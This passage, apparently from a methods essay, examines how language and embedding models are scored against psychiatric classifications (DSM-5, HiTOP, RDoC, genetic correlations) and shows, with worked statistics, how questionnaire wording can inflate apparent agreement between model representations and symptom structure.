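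If they succeed, a model that diagnoses brief psychotic disorder in a woman who fell ill ten days after giving birth could be right under one version of the manual and wrong under the next, even though neither her illness nor the model had changed. A drop in the model's score would reflect the age of its reference framework. MentalBench is already somewhat out of date, since it cites the 2013 DSM-5 rather than the 2022 revision.

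The benchmark's developers could repair it fairly easily by adding a disorder to the graph, writing the rules that separate it from its neighbours and generating new cases. Models are harder to update because their training data includes decades of textbooks, case notes and forum posts that use the older categories. That data may well contain more pages that list Rett syndrome with autism than pages that explain its removal. Developers can put the current criteria in the prompt, but they would need to test whether the model then follows them or reverts to what it learned in training.

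A change to the DSM's structure would cause more trouble for an answer key based on it than new categories would. A patient might hear voices and have had periods of depression, but have a history too patchy to distinguish schizophrenia from schizoaffective disorder. In an ambiguous MentalBench case like this, an answer is correct only if it names both disorders. Under the committee's proposal, a clinician could record "psychosis" and wait to learn more, but MentalBench doesn't offer that answer.

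## Depression, anxiety and trauma grouped in two ways

Generalised anxiety disorder is persistent worry that a person finds hard to control. The DSM-5 puts it in a chapter with panic disorder and social anxiety disorder. HiTOP, the dimensional model based on how symptoms occur together, groups it with depression and PTSD. An AI model that has learned one of these groupings perfectly can score about zero on the other.

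### How HiTOP is built

The analysis starts with a table of correlations. Researchers ask many people about many symptoms, then calculate how strongly each symptom correlates with every other. People who worry a lot also tend to sleep badly and feel low, so those three symptoms correlate fairly strongly. A fear of spiders also correlates with them, but less strongly.

Factor analysis tries to reproduce this table from a few unobserved variables, called factors. Each symptom has a loading on a factor, a number for how strongly the two are related. If there is only one factor, the predicted correlation between symptoms $i$ and $j$ is the product of their loadings:

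$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j.$$

Suppose low mood has a loading of 0.8, worry 0.7 and poor sleep 0.5. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.56 between low mood and worry, 0.40 between low mood and poor sleep, and 0.35 between worry and poor sleep. If the real correlations look very different, the researchers try two factors, or more. For symptoms on different factors, the prediction also includes $\varphi$, the correlation between the factors:

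$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\varphi\,\lambda_j.$$

Because factors usually correlate, researchers can run the same procedure on the factors themselves to get broader ones, which is how HiTOP gets its levels. HiTOP groups narrow symptoms into syndromes, such as depression, then syndromes into subfactors, and subfactors into six spectra. The distress subfactor covers depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD, while the fear subfactor covers panic, social anxiety and phobias. Both belong to the internalising spectrum, which comes under the general factor.

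*The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*, by Kotov, Krueger and colleagues (2017), proposed this hierarchy as an alternative to the traditional manuals. The hierarchy draws together many separate studies, and no single analysis produced all of it. In *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* (Psychiatry at the Margins), Aftab, who led a paper on HiTOP's assumptions with members of its consortium, describes the official diagram as a conceptual summary. The diagram has no exact loadings.

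He also warns against treating a factor as a hidden cause. Worry can keep someone awake, the lost sleep makes them tired, and the tiredness gives them more to worry about. Factor analysis would find a factor even if these symptoms were correlated only because they affect one another.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

Almost everyone in this debate favours dimensions of some kind, but they often mean different things by the word. *What is a psychopathology dimension?* (Hopwood, Morey and Markon, 2023) distinguishes three uses of it.

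The loosest kind of dimension is a continuous variable, meaning any score that can be higher or lower. The total on a depression questionnaire qualifies, and so would the total on a questionnaire that was half about sleep and half about spiders. A unidimensional scale also needs items related closely enough for one factor to explain their correlations, and the sleep-and-spiders questionnaire would probably fail this requirement. A distinct dimension must also be distinguishable from its neighbours. A scale of "gloominess" might be unidimensional but not distinct, because it measured the same thing as an existing depression scale.

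HiTOP uses the strictest sense of "dimensional". If the next DSM adds a severity rating to every diagnosis, its editors could correctly call the manual more dimensional, but it would not be more dimensional in HiTOP's sense. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), Aftab gives HiTOP's distress subfactor as an example that meets the strict standard, because it is "demonstrably distinct from the Fear subfactor".

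### Five conditions and ten pairs

The DSM-5 puts generalised anxiety, panic and social anxiety in its anxiety chapter, and depression and PTSD in separate chapters of their own. The table lists the ten possible pairs of these five conditions. A 1 means that a scheme puts both conditions in the same group, and a 0 means that it separates them.

| Pair | DSM-5 chapter | HiTOP subfactor |
|---|---|---|
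| Panic and social anxiety | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised anxiety and panic | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised anxiety and social anxiety | 1 | 0 |
| Depression and generalised anxiety | 0 | 1 |
| Depression and PTSD | 0 | 1 |
| Generalised anxiety and PTSD | 0 | 1 |
| Depression and panic | 0 | 0 |
| Depression and social anxiety | 0 | 0 |
| PTSD and panic | 0 | 0 |
| PTSD and social anxiety | 0 | 0 |

Correlating the two columns is representational similarity analysis in miniature. With only two possible values, the rank correlation equals the ordinary one, and it depends on four counts. Both schemes join one pair, only the DSM-5 joins two, only HiTOP joins three, and neither joins four. So

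$$r=\frac{1\times4-2\times3}{\sqrt{3\times7\times4\times6}}=\frac{-2}{\sqrt{504}}\approx-0.09.$$

A model that had learned the DSM-5's chapters perfectly would therefore score −0.09 against HiTOP. The two schemes match on five of the ten pairs, slightly fewer than the 5.4 expected by chance.

With only five conditions in the example, there are ten ways to pick three for a shared chapter. Nine of them give the same score against HiTOP, −0.09, and the tenth (depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD) gives 0.80. A developer who saw −0.09 therefore couldn't tell whether the model had reproduced the DSM-5 grouping or picked three conditions at random.

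The result also depends on which level of HiTOP is used. All five conditions belong to the internalising spectrum, so at the spectrum level every pair gets a 1. The score is then undefined, because a correlation can't be calculated when all the values in one column are the same.

### Evidence from health records

Ehteshami and Waldman (2025), in *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program*, tested whether the split between fear and distress holds up in patients, using electronic records from a large US health study. They examined how 39 diagnoses occurred together over the lives of 127,963 people with at least one psychiatric diagnosis.

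A model with one general factor fitted worst. The best had six correlated factors: fear, distress, externalising problems such as conduct disorder, substance use, thought problems such as schizophrenia, and neurodevelopmental disorders. These clearly resemble HiTOP's six spectra but aren't identical, since HiTOP places fear and distress a level lower. The structure was almost the same in two random halves of the sample, and leaving out any one diagnosis barely changed the loadings of the rest. The six-factor model also did better than 1,000 versions that assigned the diagnoses to factors at random, though this is a weak test.

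The five-condition example depends on the split between fear and distress, which is weakly supported. A model that merged the two into one internalising factor fitted practically as well, and the separate factors correlated at 0.898. Merging them makes little difference to the fit because the two-factor model predicts similar correlations within and between factors. Average loadings on fear and distress were around 0.5. With loadings of exactly 0.5, two diagnoses on the same factor should correlate at $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and two on different factors at $0.5\times0.898\times0.5\approx0.22$.

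Ehteshami and Waldman kept the distress and fear factors separate because they related differently to other variables. For example, distress was more strongly linked than fear to being female and to disturbed sleep. Part of the sleep link comes from the DSM's own definitions, because disturbed sleep is a criterion for depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD, but not for panic or social anxiety. Distress and fear look like a borderline case by Hopwood's strictest standard.

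A correlation of group memberships does not measure how far apart a model places the groups. A model would score −0.09 against the DSM-5 whether it placed the fear and distress groups very close together or at opposite ends of its map. To judge whether that map is reasonable, a developer has to look at the distances themselves.

The study has other limits. Its data were DSM diagnoses, so it could move depression to a different group but couldn't show that depression should be split in two. Clinicians' habits also affect which diagnoses appear together in a record. Because everyone in the sample had at least one diagnosis, a person without depression had to have something else, which tends to lower the correlations between diagnoses.

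Ehteshami and Waldman also tested the general factor at the top of HiTOP's hierarchy, using models in which every diagnosis loads on that factor as well as a specific one. These models often did better on the conventional measures of fit, but their loadings varied much more between the two halves of the sample. They read this instability as evidence against a general factor.

Evidence other than the correlations is more favourable to HiTOP. Rief, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, report that its dimensions predict impairment, treatment-seeking and suicidality better than traditional diagnoses do. In one study they cite, clinicians who applied both systems to a written case rated HiTOP as more useful than the DSM. But most of the research behind HiTOP used white, Western samples, and its official questionnaire was still in development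 when they wrote. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* describes the lack of a comprehensive, validated measure as an obstacle to treatment research, because researchers who say they are measuring the same dimension often ask about quite different things.

### Whales and sharks

Haeffel, Jeronimus and colleagues (2022), in *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations*, liken HiTOP to a folk classification, arguing that it groups symptoms by similarity and ignores their causes. Someone who grouped animals this way might put whales with sharks, because both are large, live in the sea and swim with fins. Biologists separate them because they group animals by common descent. On this view, factor analysis makes a folk classification more precise but not more correct.

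Among other things, they criticize the distress group, calling it "untenable" to group people with depression and people with PTSD by shared symptoms without understanding what causes either condition. Influenza and Lyme disease both cause fatigue, headache and aching limbs, but they need different treatments. Conversely, two people with lupus can have hardly any symptoms in common.

Haeffel and colleagues are also unconvinced by the argument from comorbidity, the tendency of patients to have several diagnoses at once. HiTOP's supporters often take this as a sign that the DSM has split one condition into several. Haeffel's group replies that separate illnesses often occur together. About 60% of Americans over 65 have at least two chronic medical conditions, yet no one proposes merging diabetes and kidney disease into one diagnosis for that reason.

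These are good points, but the whale is a worse example than it looks. Linnaeus classified whales as mammals in 1758, a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He did so without a theory of common descent, because he had noticed that whales have lungs and suckle their young. A factor analysis that included lungs, milk and warm blood might well separate whales from sharks too. But psychiatric researchers mostly have self-reported symptoms to work with, and don't know which of them, if any, are as useful for classification as milk is for identifying mammals.

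DeYoung and colleagues replied for the HiTOP consortium in *Answering Questions About the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*. They mainly argue that HiTOP classifies symptoms rather than people. It describes a patient by a position on each dimension, and two patients with the same high distress score may have different illnesses. They accept that the system is descriptive, and say the consortium designed it so that new data can prove parts of it wrong.

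The critics' rejoinder, *HiTOP is Not an Improvement Over the DSM* (2021), came out before the original article reached print. Haeffel and colleagues answer that any useful clinical tool has to tell people apart, which means grouping them. They imagine four patients who fill in a symptom questionnaire at a hospital and get the wrong result in three cases. Two report the same respiratory symptoms, but one has Covid-19 and the other has influenza. A third has Covid-19 with stomach symptoms, which the questionnaire scores as norovirus. The fourth seems to have a cold but has bronchitis.

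DeYoung and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrow point, since a description of symptoms isn't a diagnosis. But this defence limits what can be claimed for HiTOP. Haeffel and colleagues quote consortium members who had said that it could help to "carve nature at its joints", and that claim needs evidence about causes, which a description of symptoms doesn't provide. The hospital example is an equally strong objection to the DSM, because both systems rest on symptoms, as Haeffel and colleagues admit. They prefer the DSM because clinicians can already use it, because it records things like course and duration, and because nobody had yet shown that patients do better when their therapist uses HiTOP. They suggest assigning therapists at random to one system or the other, which seems the right test of usefulness but wouldn't show where generalised anxiety belongs.

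Haeffel and colleagues also object to the method. Many different factor solutions can fit the same data, and researchers usually choose one in which each symptom belongs mainly to a single factor, because it is easier to read. Haeffel and colleagues compare this to freezing water in an ice tray and concluding that ice comes in cubes. Their objection to factors that don't overlap doesn't apply to the health-records study, whose factors correlate strongly. But Ehteshami and Waldman concede that tying most diagnoses to one factor each may have produced more factors than were needed to fit the data. In the rejoinder's supplement, Haeffel and colleagues also quote Thomas Achenbach, who co-wrote the 2017 HiTOP paper and later called the model "a conceptual representation of the authors' interpretations" of earlier studies.

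In Psychiatry at the Margins, Aftab partly agrees with the critics. He writes that data on which symptoms occur together can't show that a hierarchy is the right way to arrange them. That requires other evidence, such as biological markers that correspond to particular levels of the hierarchy.

### What RDoC offers

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) were an attempt to start from that other kind of evidence. The project began in 2009, partly because diagnoses were poor at predicting who would respond to treatment. RDoC lists broad areas of functioning, including responses to threat, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, arousal and movement. Researchers can study each through genes, brain circuits, behaviour or what people report about themselves.

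RDoC has no column in the table of ten pairs. A researcher who followed it might recruit people across all five conditions, measure how each person reacts to a threat, and ignore the diagnoses. Rief and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RDoC is a research framework, not a classification system, and that it did not yet provide answers to economic or cross-cultural questions. Some critics doubt that severe mental illness is an extreme of normal functioning. Others complain that the framework favours familiar biology. In spring 2019 its tables contained 33 mentions of dopamine or serotonin and none of the molecules that recent genetic studies had implicated. Its leaders reply that they always meant the tables to change. A developer could use RDoC to describe what an experiment measured, but not as an answer key for diagnoses.

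### Genetics as an arbiter

Genetic data come closer to settling which conditions belong together. A genetic correlation measures how far the genetic variants that raise the risk of one condition also raise the risk of another. It is 0 if the variants' effects on the two conditions are unrelated and 1 if they match completely.

The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, in *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), analysed data from over a million cases. Five genetic factors explained, on average, about two-thirds of the genetic variance in each disorder. One factor covered depression, PTSD and anxiety, and each pair of these had a genetic correlation above 0.8. The DSM-5 puts the three in separate chapters, while HiTOP groups them in its internalising spectrum, so the genetic evidence favours HiTOP on this point.

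The consortium's analysis can't resolve the five-condition example because it treated anxiety disorders as a single condition. It therefore can't show whether generalised anxiety is genetically closer to depression or to panic. Its results also don't fully match either classification. Anorexia shared a factor with obsessive–compulsive disorder, whereas HiTOP counts eating problems as internalising. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder formed another factor, although the DSM-5 puts them in separate chapters.

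The genetic evidence for the general factor is mixed. When the consortium added one above the other five factors, the model still fitted well, at 0.959 on an index where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.971 without it. But 117 places in the genome had clearly different effects on the five factors, which a general factor can't capture. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* fitted a single factor directly to 11 disorders, with no groups in between, and got a much worse fit of 0.82. The five-factor structure seems fairly stable. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* reports a fit of 0.97 for a similar five-factor model of 13 disorders after updating the data on depression, bipolar disorder and PTSD. However, many of these studies reuse the same patients' data, so they are only partly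 independent.

Haeffel and colleagues asked for evidence about causes before anyone grouped depression with PTSD, and a genetic correlation above 0.8 is such evidence. They could fairly reply that a shared cause doesn't make two conditions one disease, since smoking contributes to both heart disease and cancer. A PTSD diagnosis also requires a traumatic event, which a depression diagnosis doesn't. Part of the overlap may come from the definitions, since low mood and poor sleep count towards both diagnoses.

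Genetics can't provide a fully independent test of a taxonomy, because someone first has to decide who has each disorder. The consortium found a genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia of 0.22 in people of European-like ancestry and 0.45 in people of East Asian-like ancestry. Earlier work had traced this difference to a single group of patients with severe, recurrent depression, so it apparently reflects a stricter definition of depression rather than a difference between populations. Most of the consortium's other analyses covered only people of European-like ancestry, so its five factors may not hold in other populations.

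### Disorder names and diagnostic criteria

*Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures of human psychological traits* (Xu, Obradovich and colleagues, 2025) compares how ten embedding models represent the names of six disorders with the genetic correlations between those disorders. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. The similarities between the names' embeddings explained up to 29% of the variance in the genetic correlations. When the researchers replaced the names with the main symptom criteria from the DSM-5, the similarities explained almost none of the variance.

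Xu and colleagues suggest that everyday and scientific writing about the disorders contains an implicit taxonomy, shaped by which problems people see occurring together, and that this taxonomy is closer to biology than the DSM's criteria. They think the finding points to a possible weakness in formal diagnosis. If they are right, a developer who checks a model against the DSM-5 could train it to abandon a more accurate grouping of the disorders.

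They did not test this explanation, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Genetic studies rely largely on people whose diagnoses follow the DSM or the ICD. The name "schizophrenia" and the criteria for schizophrenia are meant to pick out the same patients, so a mismatch between the text of the criteria and the genetic data can't show that the criteria pick out the wrong people. It may only show that embedding models handle lists badly. A name is one to three words long, while the criteria list many symptoms with minimum counts and durations, and a model can represent two lists as similar because they share a format. The same models did much better on the 12 short items of a neuroticism questionnaire, where the best model explained 51% of the variance. Researchers could easily check whether the format is the problem by rewriting the criteria as short, plain sentences.

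The names might also match the genetics well because the models' training text probably includes genetics papers. These papers often discuss schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together because the two share so many risk variants. A model could learn the association from them, in which case the match would partly reflect what geneticists had already published.

The test is also small. Six disorders make only 15 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent, since each disorder appears in five of them. Explaining 29% of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.54, which the best of ten models could reach partly by luck with so few pairs. The paper's results section lists generalised anxiety and PTSD among the six disorders, but its methods section has anorexia and autism in their place. This matters because depression, anxiety and PTSD are so close genetically that a model could do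 well on the first list mostly by grouping those three together.

Using the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's 14 disorders would give 91 pairs and make the test much fairer. Someone could also train a small model on text that excludes genetics papers and see whether the names still match.

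## Symptom maps and the wording of questionnaires

People who have lost interest in things often have little energy as well, so answers to questions about the two symptoms correlate. A language model can predict many such correlations from the text of the questions alone. It may have learned from its training text which symptoms occur together in people, or only that related questions use related words.

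### Predicting answers from questions

The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis* describes a study that Joseph Kambeitz, Kai Vogeley and colleagues published in Nature Mental Health in November 2025. They used over 50,000 completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, psychosis risk and autism, from four data sets ranging from 1,099 to 39,755 people. For each pair of questionnaire items, they calculated how strongly people's answers correlated. They then used GPT-3, Llama and BERT to turn the text of the items into embeddings and calculated how similar the embeddings were.

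The correlation between the two sets of numbers ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. The team also trained separate machine-learning models to predict the answer correlations from the embeddings, and their predictions correlated with the real values at 0.33 to 0.81. These models had learned from people's answers how to use the embeddings, so their results need more caution. Only the first correlations show what the wording predicts by itself, and even 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

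A year earlier, Martin Lopez, Joyner and Thompson (2024) at Berkeley had found something similar in *Natural Language Semantics Encode Key Dimensions of Psychopathology*, which compared wording and answers on three long inventories. The correlation was 0.57 for externalising problems, 0.26 for internalising problems and 0.28 for the traits behind personality disorders. At the level of subscales, the average correlation was higher for internalising problems (0.47) and personality disorder traits (0.56), and about the same for externalising problems (0.55).

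Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, got a higher figure from a 42-item scale of depression, anxiety and stress that 39,775 people had completed. With the best of ten embedding models the correlation was 0.77, and with the worst it was 0.50. For 40 of the 42 items, the item with the most strongly correlated answers was among the three most similar in wording. (One of the Cologne data sets is almost exactly this size, so the two studies may share most of their respondents.)

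Ravenda and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. Respondents may answer two statements alike because the statements mean nearly the same thing, in which case factor analysis partly recovers what the questionnaire's writers put into it. Or the models may have absorbed people's shared knowledge of which problems go together, and that knowledge may be right. It can also be wrong, which is why *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* compares society's concepts with the symptoms people report.

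### What similar wording can explain

One item on the 42-item scale is "I felt I was close to panic". Another describes being so anxious in some situations that it was a relief when they ended. Anyone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whatever the true structure of anxiety disorders. A model can therefore predict this correlation from the meaning of the English sentences, without any information about how the disorders are structured.

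Insomnia and physical complaints are a harder test because people describe them in different terms. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) discusses a study by Kojima and colleagues that factor-analysed 145 Japanese symptom items twice, once using people's answers and once using the similarity of the items' wording. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the first analysis but not in the second. They presumably occur together for bodily reasons, which the wording doesn't reveal.

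Both of Kojima's analyses also produced a general factor on which every item loaded. The two general factors were nearly identical, with a congruence of 0.97 (1 means the same pattern of loadings). This gives only limited support to the general factor at the top of HiTOP, because embeddings of unrelated sentences tend to be somewhat similar, so a general factor will appear in almost any set of texts. Congruence is also high whenever all the loadings are positive. Two unrelated sets of loadings, each spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, would have a congruence of about 0.96.

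Items in different questionnaires can also overlap in wording. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, used the answers of 502 German speakers to a general personality inventory and an inventory of troublesome personality traits. They tested 12 models that read two items together and rate their similarity. The best model's ratings explained 37% of the variance in how strongly the scales of one inventory correlated with those of the other. Psychologists usually take such correlations as evidence that two scales measure related things.

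The 37% came from English versions of the items, although the participants had answered in German. The meaning of an item evidently matters more than its exact words. The choice of model also matters a great deal. One model trained on English explained 30% of the variance with the English texts and 6% with the German ones, and two others explained almost nothing in either language.

*Language or Syndrome?* compared embeddings with the answers of 985 people and found similar clusters and a similar general factor in both. But the answers were more strongly associated with the participants' mental health histories than the embeddings were. One would expect this if the texts contain much of the structure of a questionnaire but much less information about who has been ill.

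Genetic correlations between questionnaire items depend on how the items are worded, even though DNA doesn't, because geneticists calculate these correlations from people's answers. If people answer two items alike because the items mean nearly the same thing, the genetic correlation will also be high. This applies to the closest match with genetics that Xu and colleagues found, which used the 12 items of a neuroticism questionnaire.

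### A symptom map from Reddit

Posts on internet forums avoid some of these difficulties, because people write them in their own words. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) used posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health (such as r/depression and r/socialanxiety) and 11 about other subjects, like fitness and legal advice. They embedded the posts with two versions of the Qwen3 embedding model, averaged the embeddings within each community, and measured the distances between the averages.

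For the reference framework, two coders filled in a matrix with a row for each community and a column for each of 14 symptoms, marking each symptom as present or absent. One had a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics. A third person settled their disagreements. The coders agreed on 94.1% of the 392 cells, with a kappa of 0.81. The percentage is slightly inflated because 154 of the cells belong to the 11 control communities, which have no symptoms by design. If all 23 disagreements were in the other 238 cells, the coders agreed on about 90% of those.

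The distance between two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. If $S_c$ is the set of symptoms marked for community $c$, then

$$d(c,c')=1-\frac{|S_c\cap S_{c'}|}{|S_c\cup S_{c'}|}.$$

Among the 17 mental health communities, the smaller model's distances had an RSA of 0.541 with the matrix. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict which community a post came from, the RSA rose to 0.712. The larger model's RSA rose from 0.628 to 0.763.

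These are respectable figures, but the matrix oddly places depression much closer to schizophrenia than to anxiety. It lists nine symptoms for r/depression and seven for r/schizophrenia, all of which r/depression also has, so the distance between them is $1-7/9\approx0.22$. It lists five symptoms for the anxiety community, four of which r/depression also has, so the distance between those two is $1-4/10=0.60$.

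This happens because none of the 14 columns is for hallucinations, delusions or mania. Without them, schizophrenia looks like a milder depression. However, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium found that depression is genetically much closer to anxiety than to schizophrenia, and HiTOP also groups depression with anxiety. A model that agreed with either would score lower here, even though its placement of these three communities would be sensible.

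The fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. Its labels were the communities people had chosen, and nobody checked whether a person posting in r/bipolarreddit had bipolar disorder. The rise to 0.712 came even though Zhu and colleagues gave the model no symptom labels. Perhaps people choose communities largely by their symptoms, so a model that learns to tell the communities apart also learns about symptoms.

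But the matrix and the posts are not independent. The coders could mark a symptom as present if it appeared in the DSM-5's criteria, in RDoC, or in the community's own description or rules. Those descriptions and rules also influence who joins and what they write about. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how moderators describe their communities.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether subject matter explained the match by calculating which topics each community tended to discuss and controlling for topic similarity. The match with the matrix fell from 0.703 to 0.42 before fine-tuning and from 0.758 to 0.47 after it. The 0.703 and 0.758 are for all 28 communities, so the check apparently didn't focus on the 17. In the full set, just separating mental health communities from the rest gives a correlation of 0.71 with the matrix. We therefore can't tell from this check how much of the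 0.541 or the 0.712 would remain.

Statistically controlling for topic also removes some of the information about symptoms, because someone who writes about being unable to eat is both discussing a topic and reporting a symptom. The true figure for symptoms probably lies between the controlled and uncontrolled results, and these data can't narrow it down much further.

Zhu and colleagues describe the matrix as a benchmark for comparing communities, "not as a clinical diagnostic ontology", and say that a good match would not mean that a model had recovered a clinical taxonomy. A developer who cited the 0.712 as evidence of psychiatric knowledge would be claiming more than they do.

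*Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities* goes further, treating similar material as evidence that HiTOP is valid. The study embedded 87,007 posts from 27 Reddit communities, factor-analysed the similarities between communities, and found factors resembling several of HiTOP's spectra, including internalising, thought disorder and substance use. The paper argues that because HiTOP comes from standard symptom lists and surveys, its structure might be an artefact of those lists, whereas Reddit posts are free of them.

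The posts came from communities that were each devoted to a particular diagnosis or trait, so the writers were already grouped by psychiatric category before the analysis began. The upper levels of the hierarchy also differed from HiTOP's. The general factor, for instance, reflected whether people attributed their problems to themselves or to outside causes. The result is still better evidence for HiTOP than another questionnaire study would be, because the writers chose their own words.

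### How scores inherit the wording of the items

Many researchers want to estimate questionnaire scores from speech, without anyone filling in the questionnaire. A common method is to measure how similar a person's speech is to each questionnaire item. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows that this method can produce a convincing map of symptoms even when the speech contains no information about the symptoms.

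Let the vector $a_i$ be the embedding of item $i$, and $e$ the embedding of something a person says. The person's score on the item is

$$p_i=a_i\cdot e,$$

which is high when the speech resembles the item. Suppose there are two items about sleep, one from a depression questionnaire and one from a PTSD questionnaire. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the embeddings have only two dimensions, with $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0.9,\,0.44)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. This is realistic, since the sleep items in the two questionnaires that Lin used have a similarity of 0.90.

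Now let each person's speech be $e=(x,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ vary independently and by the same amount, and have nothing to do with anyone's health. The scores are

$$p_1=x,\qquad p_2=0.9x+0.44y.$$

Both contain $x$, so they correlate at 0.9. The speech was random, so this correlation came entirely from the items. A researcher who saw it might conclude that depressive and traumatic sleep problems go together in patients.

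The same thing happens with any number of items. Put the item embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, and let $\Sigma$ describe how speech varies from person to person. The covariance of the scores is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p)=A^\top\Sigma A.$$

If speech varies equally in every direction, $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$ and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p)=\sigma^2A^\top A=\sigma^2M,$$

where $M$ is the table of similarities between the item texts. The correlation between any two scores is exactly the similarity between the two items.

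Suppose instead that people's symptoms do affect what they say, with strength $g$, and that $R$ holds the true correlations between symptoms. In Lin's model the covariance becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p)=g^2MRM+\sigma^2M.$$

The scores now contain the true correlations, but multiplied by $M$ on both sides. When $g$ is small, the second term dominates and the map again looks like the wording.

Lin acknowledges that real speech doesn't vary equally in every direction, because people talk about some subjects far more than others. The equations describe a baseline that a researcher should rule out before interpreting a symptom map. In simulations where speech contained no symptom information, the map still correlated at 0.47 with the true structure, because Lin had made the true structure partly resemble the wording, as it does in real questionnaires.

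The problem affects more than depression and PTSD. Lin collected 702 items and definitions, including RDoC's 49 construct definitions, from 35 sources. For 82% of the RDoC definitions, the most similar other definition came from the same domain, compared with 18% expected by chance. A model that scored speech against these definitions could appear to confirm RDoC's domains only because the definitions within each domain use similar language.

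### Tests on clinical interviews

Lin tested the idea on recorded interviews with 189 people, then repeated the tests on another 86. The participants had talked to a virtual interviewer and completed questionnaires with eight items on depression and 17 on PTSD. Before looking at any answers to individual items, Lin registered three predictions and finalized the code for testing them.

The first prediction was that a map of the 25 symptoms made from speech would look more like the wording of the items than like people's answers, and it did. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the speech map correlated at 0.68 with the wording and 0.42 with the answers in the first group, and at 0.63 and 0.36 in the second. Another embedding model gave the same pattern in both groups. When Lin controlled for wording, the correlation with the answers fell to 0.03 in the first group and 0.13 in the second,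 though this analysis was not among the registered tests.

The speech maps were also consistent across the two groups, correlating at 0.92, while the maps from people's own answers correlated at only 0.56. The higher correlation probably arose because both groups' speech went through the same 25 sentences, which would make it weaker evidence than a replication normally is.

Patterns that follow the wording are not all artefacts. The map of people's own answers correlated with wording at 0.59 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. Clinicians write related items for symptoms they believe are related, and they are often right. Controlling for wording can therefore also remove real structure, and Lin warns that removing a pattern doesn't prove it was a confound.

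Lin's main registered test looked for agreement between speech and answers beyond the wording. It used a procedure called whitening, which divides out the covariance that the item texts would produce:

$$W=M^{-1/2}\operatorname{Cov}(p)\,M^{-1/2}-I.$$

If speech varies as it does in the baseline, the off-diagonal entries of $W$ are zero. Any nonzero entries there may come from the symptoms or from the interview. In the first group, the question being answered explained about 11% of the variance in a typical item's scores, and the speaker explained about 4%. Lin therefore adjusted the scores for the question before whitening them.

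Two embedding models and an entailment model, which judges whether speech supports or contradicts a statement, gave six results across the two groups, ranging from −0.096 to 0.118. None was statistically significant. The highest came from the entailment model in the second group, and it disappeared when Lin used a different baseline, calculated from how each person's speech varied during the interview.

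In simulations with 189 people, Lin's test detected strong symptom structure 94% of the time but moderate structure only 15% of the time. Despite the null result, speech could easily contain moderate structure that the test missed. The answers were short (a median of 12 words in the first group and eight in the second), and the models were small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Larger models might do better, but a prompt that contains the wording of the questionnaire items would need the same check.

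### Matching the right person

Lin also ran a check that applies to every comparison of symptom maps. She assigned the questionnaire answers to the wrong people, so that one participant's interview was paired with another's answers. This does not change the agreement between the speech map and the answer map, which was 0.33 before and after for the entailment model in the first group.

This necessarily follows from the arithmetic. If everyone who sleeps badly also feels low, the two answers will correlate no matter whose name is on each questionnaire. A map of correlations contains no record of individuals, so a high RSA can't show that a model would recognise depression in the person it is talking to. The match between Reddit communities and symptoms can't show this either.

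Scores for individual people do depend on the pairing, and these results were much better. The entailment model's depression scores correlated with people's own totals at 0.54 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. Across 1,000 random reassignments of the first group's answers, the correlation was usually between −0.15 and 0.14. The real correlations were still 0.52 and 0.49 when Lin accounted for how much people said and how closely their speech matched the questionnaires' subject matter.

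So the speech contained useful information about how distressed someone was, but much less about which symptoms they had. Lin's third registered prediction was that a score for, say, sleep would correlate better with the person's answer about sleep than with their other answers. The entailment model showed a small effect of this kind only in the first group, and the two embedding models showed one only in the second.

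A model also has to distinguish a symptom from its absence, and similarity scores are bad at this. In Lin's example, from scales of the working relationship between client and therapist, one client's remark had a similarity of 0.68 to a positive statement about the relationship and 0.71 to its opposite. The entailment model scored the same two pairs 0.09 and −0.99. In 786 therapy sessions, how much the client talked about relationships explained 91% of the variance in a similarity score meant to measure the client's bond with the therapist.

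However, entailment scores were not consistently better than similarity scores at telling good counselling from bad. In the first set of sessions, they barely distinguished the two, while Lin's older similarity scores did fairly well. In a second set, entailment scores did somewhat better than similarity scores on the same items, but the margin narrowly missed the registered standard.

### Checking a claim of alignment

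A developer who reports that a model's concepts match a symptom map should also report how well the wording alone matches it, which takes only the item texts and an embedding model. The results from Kainz and colleagues suggest trying several embedding models, each with the items in a language it was trained on, because a weak or mismatched one can make the wording seem unimportant. If the developer's model barely beats this baseline, its score provides little information about illness. Developers who test for structure beyond the wording should also report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

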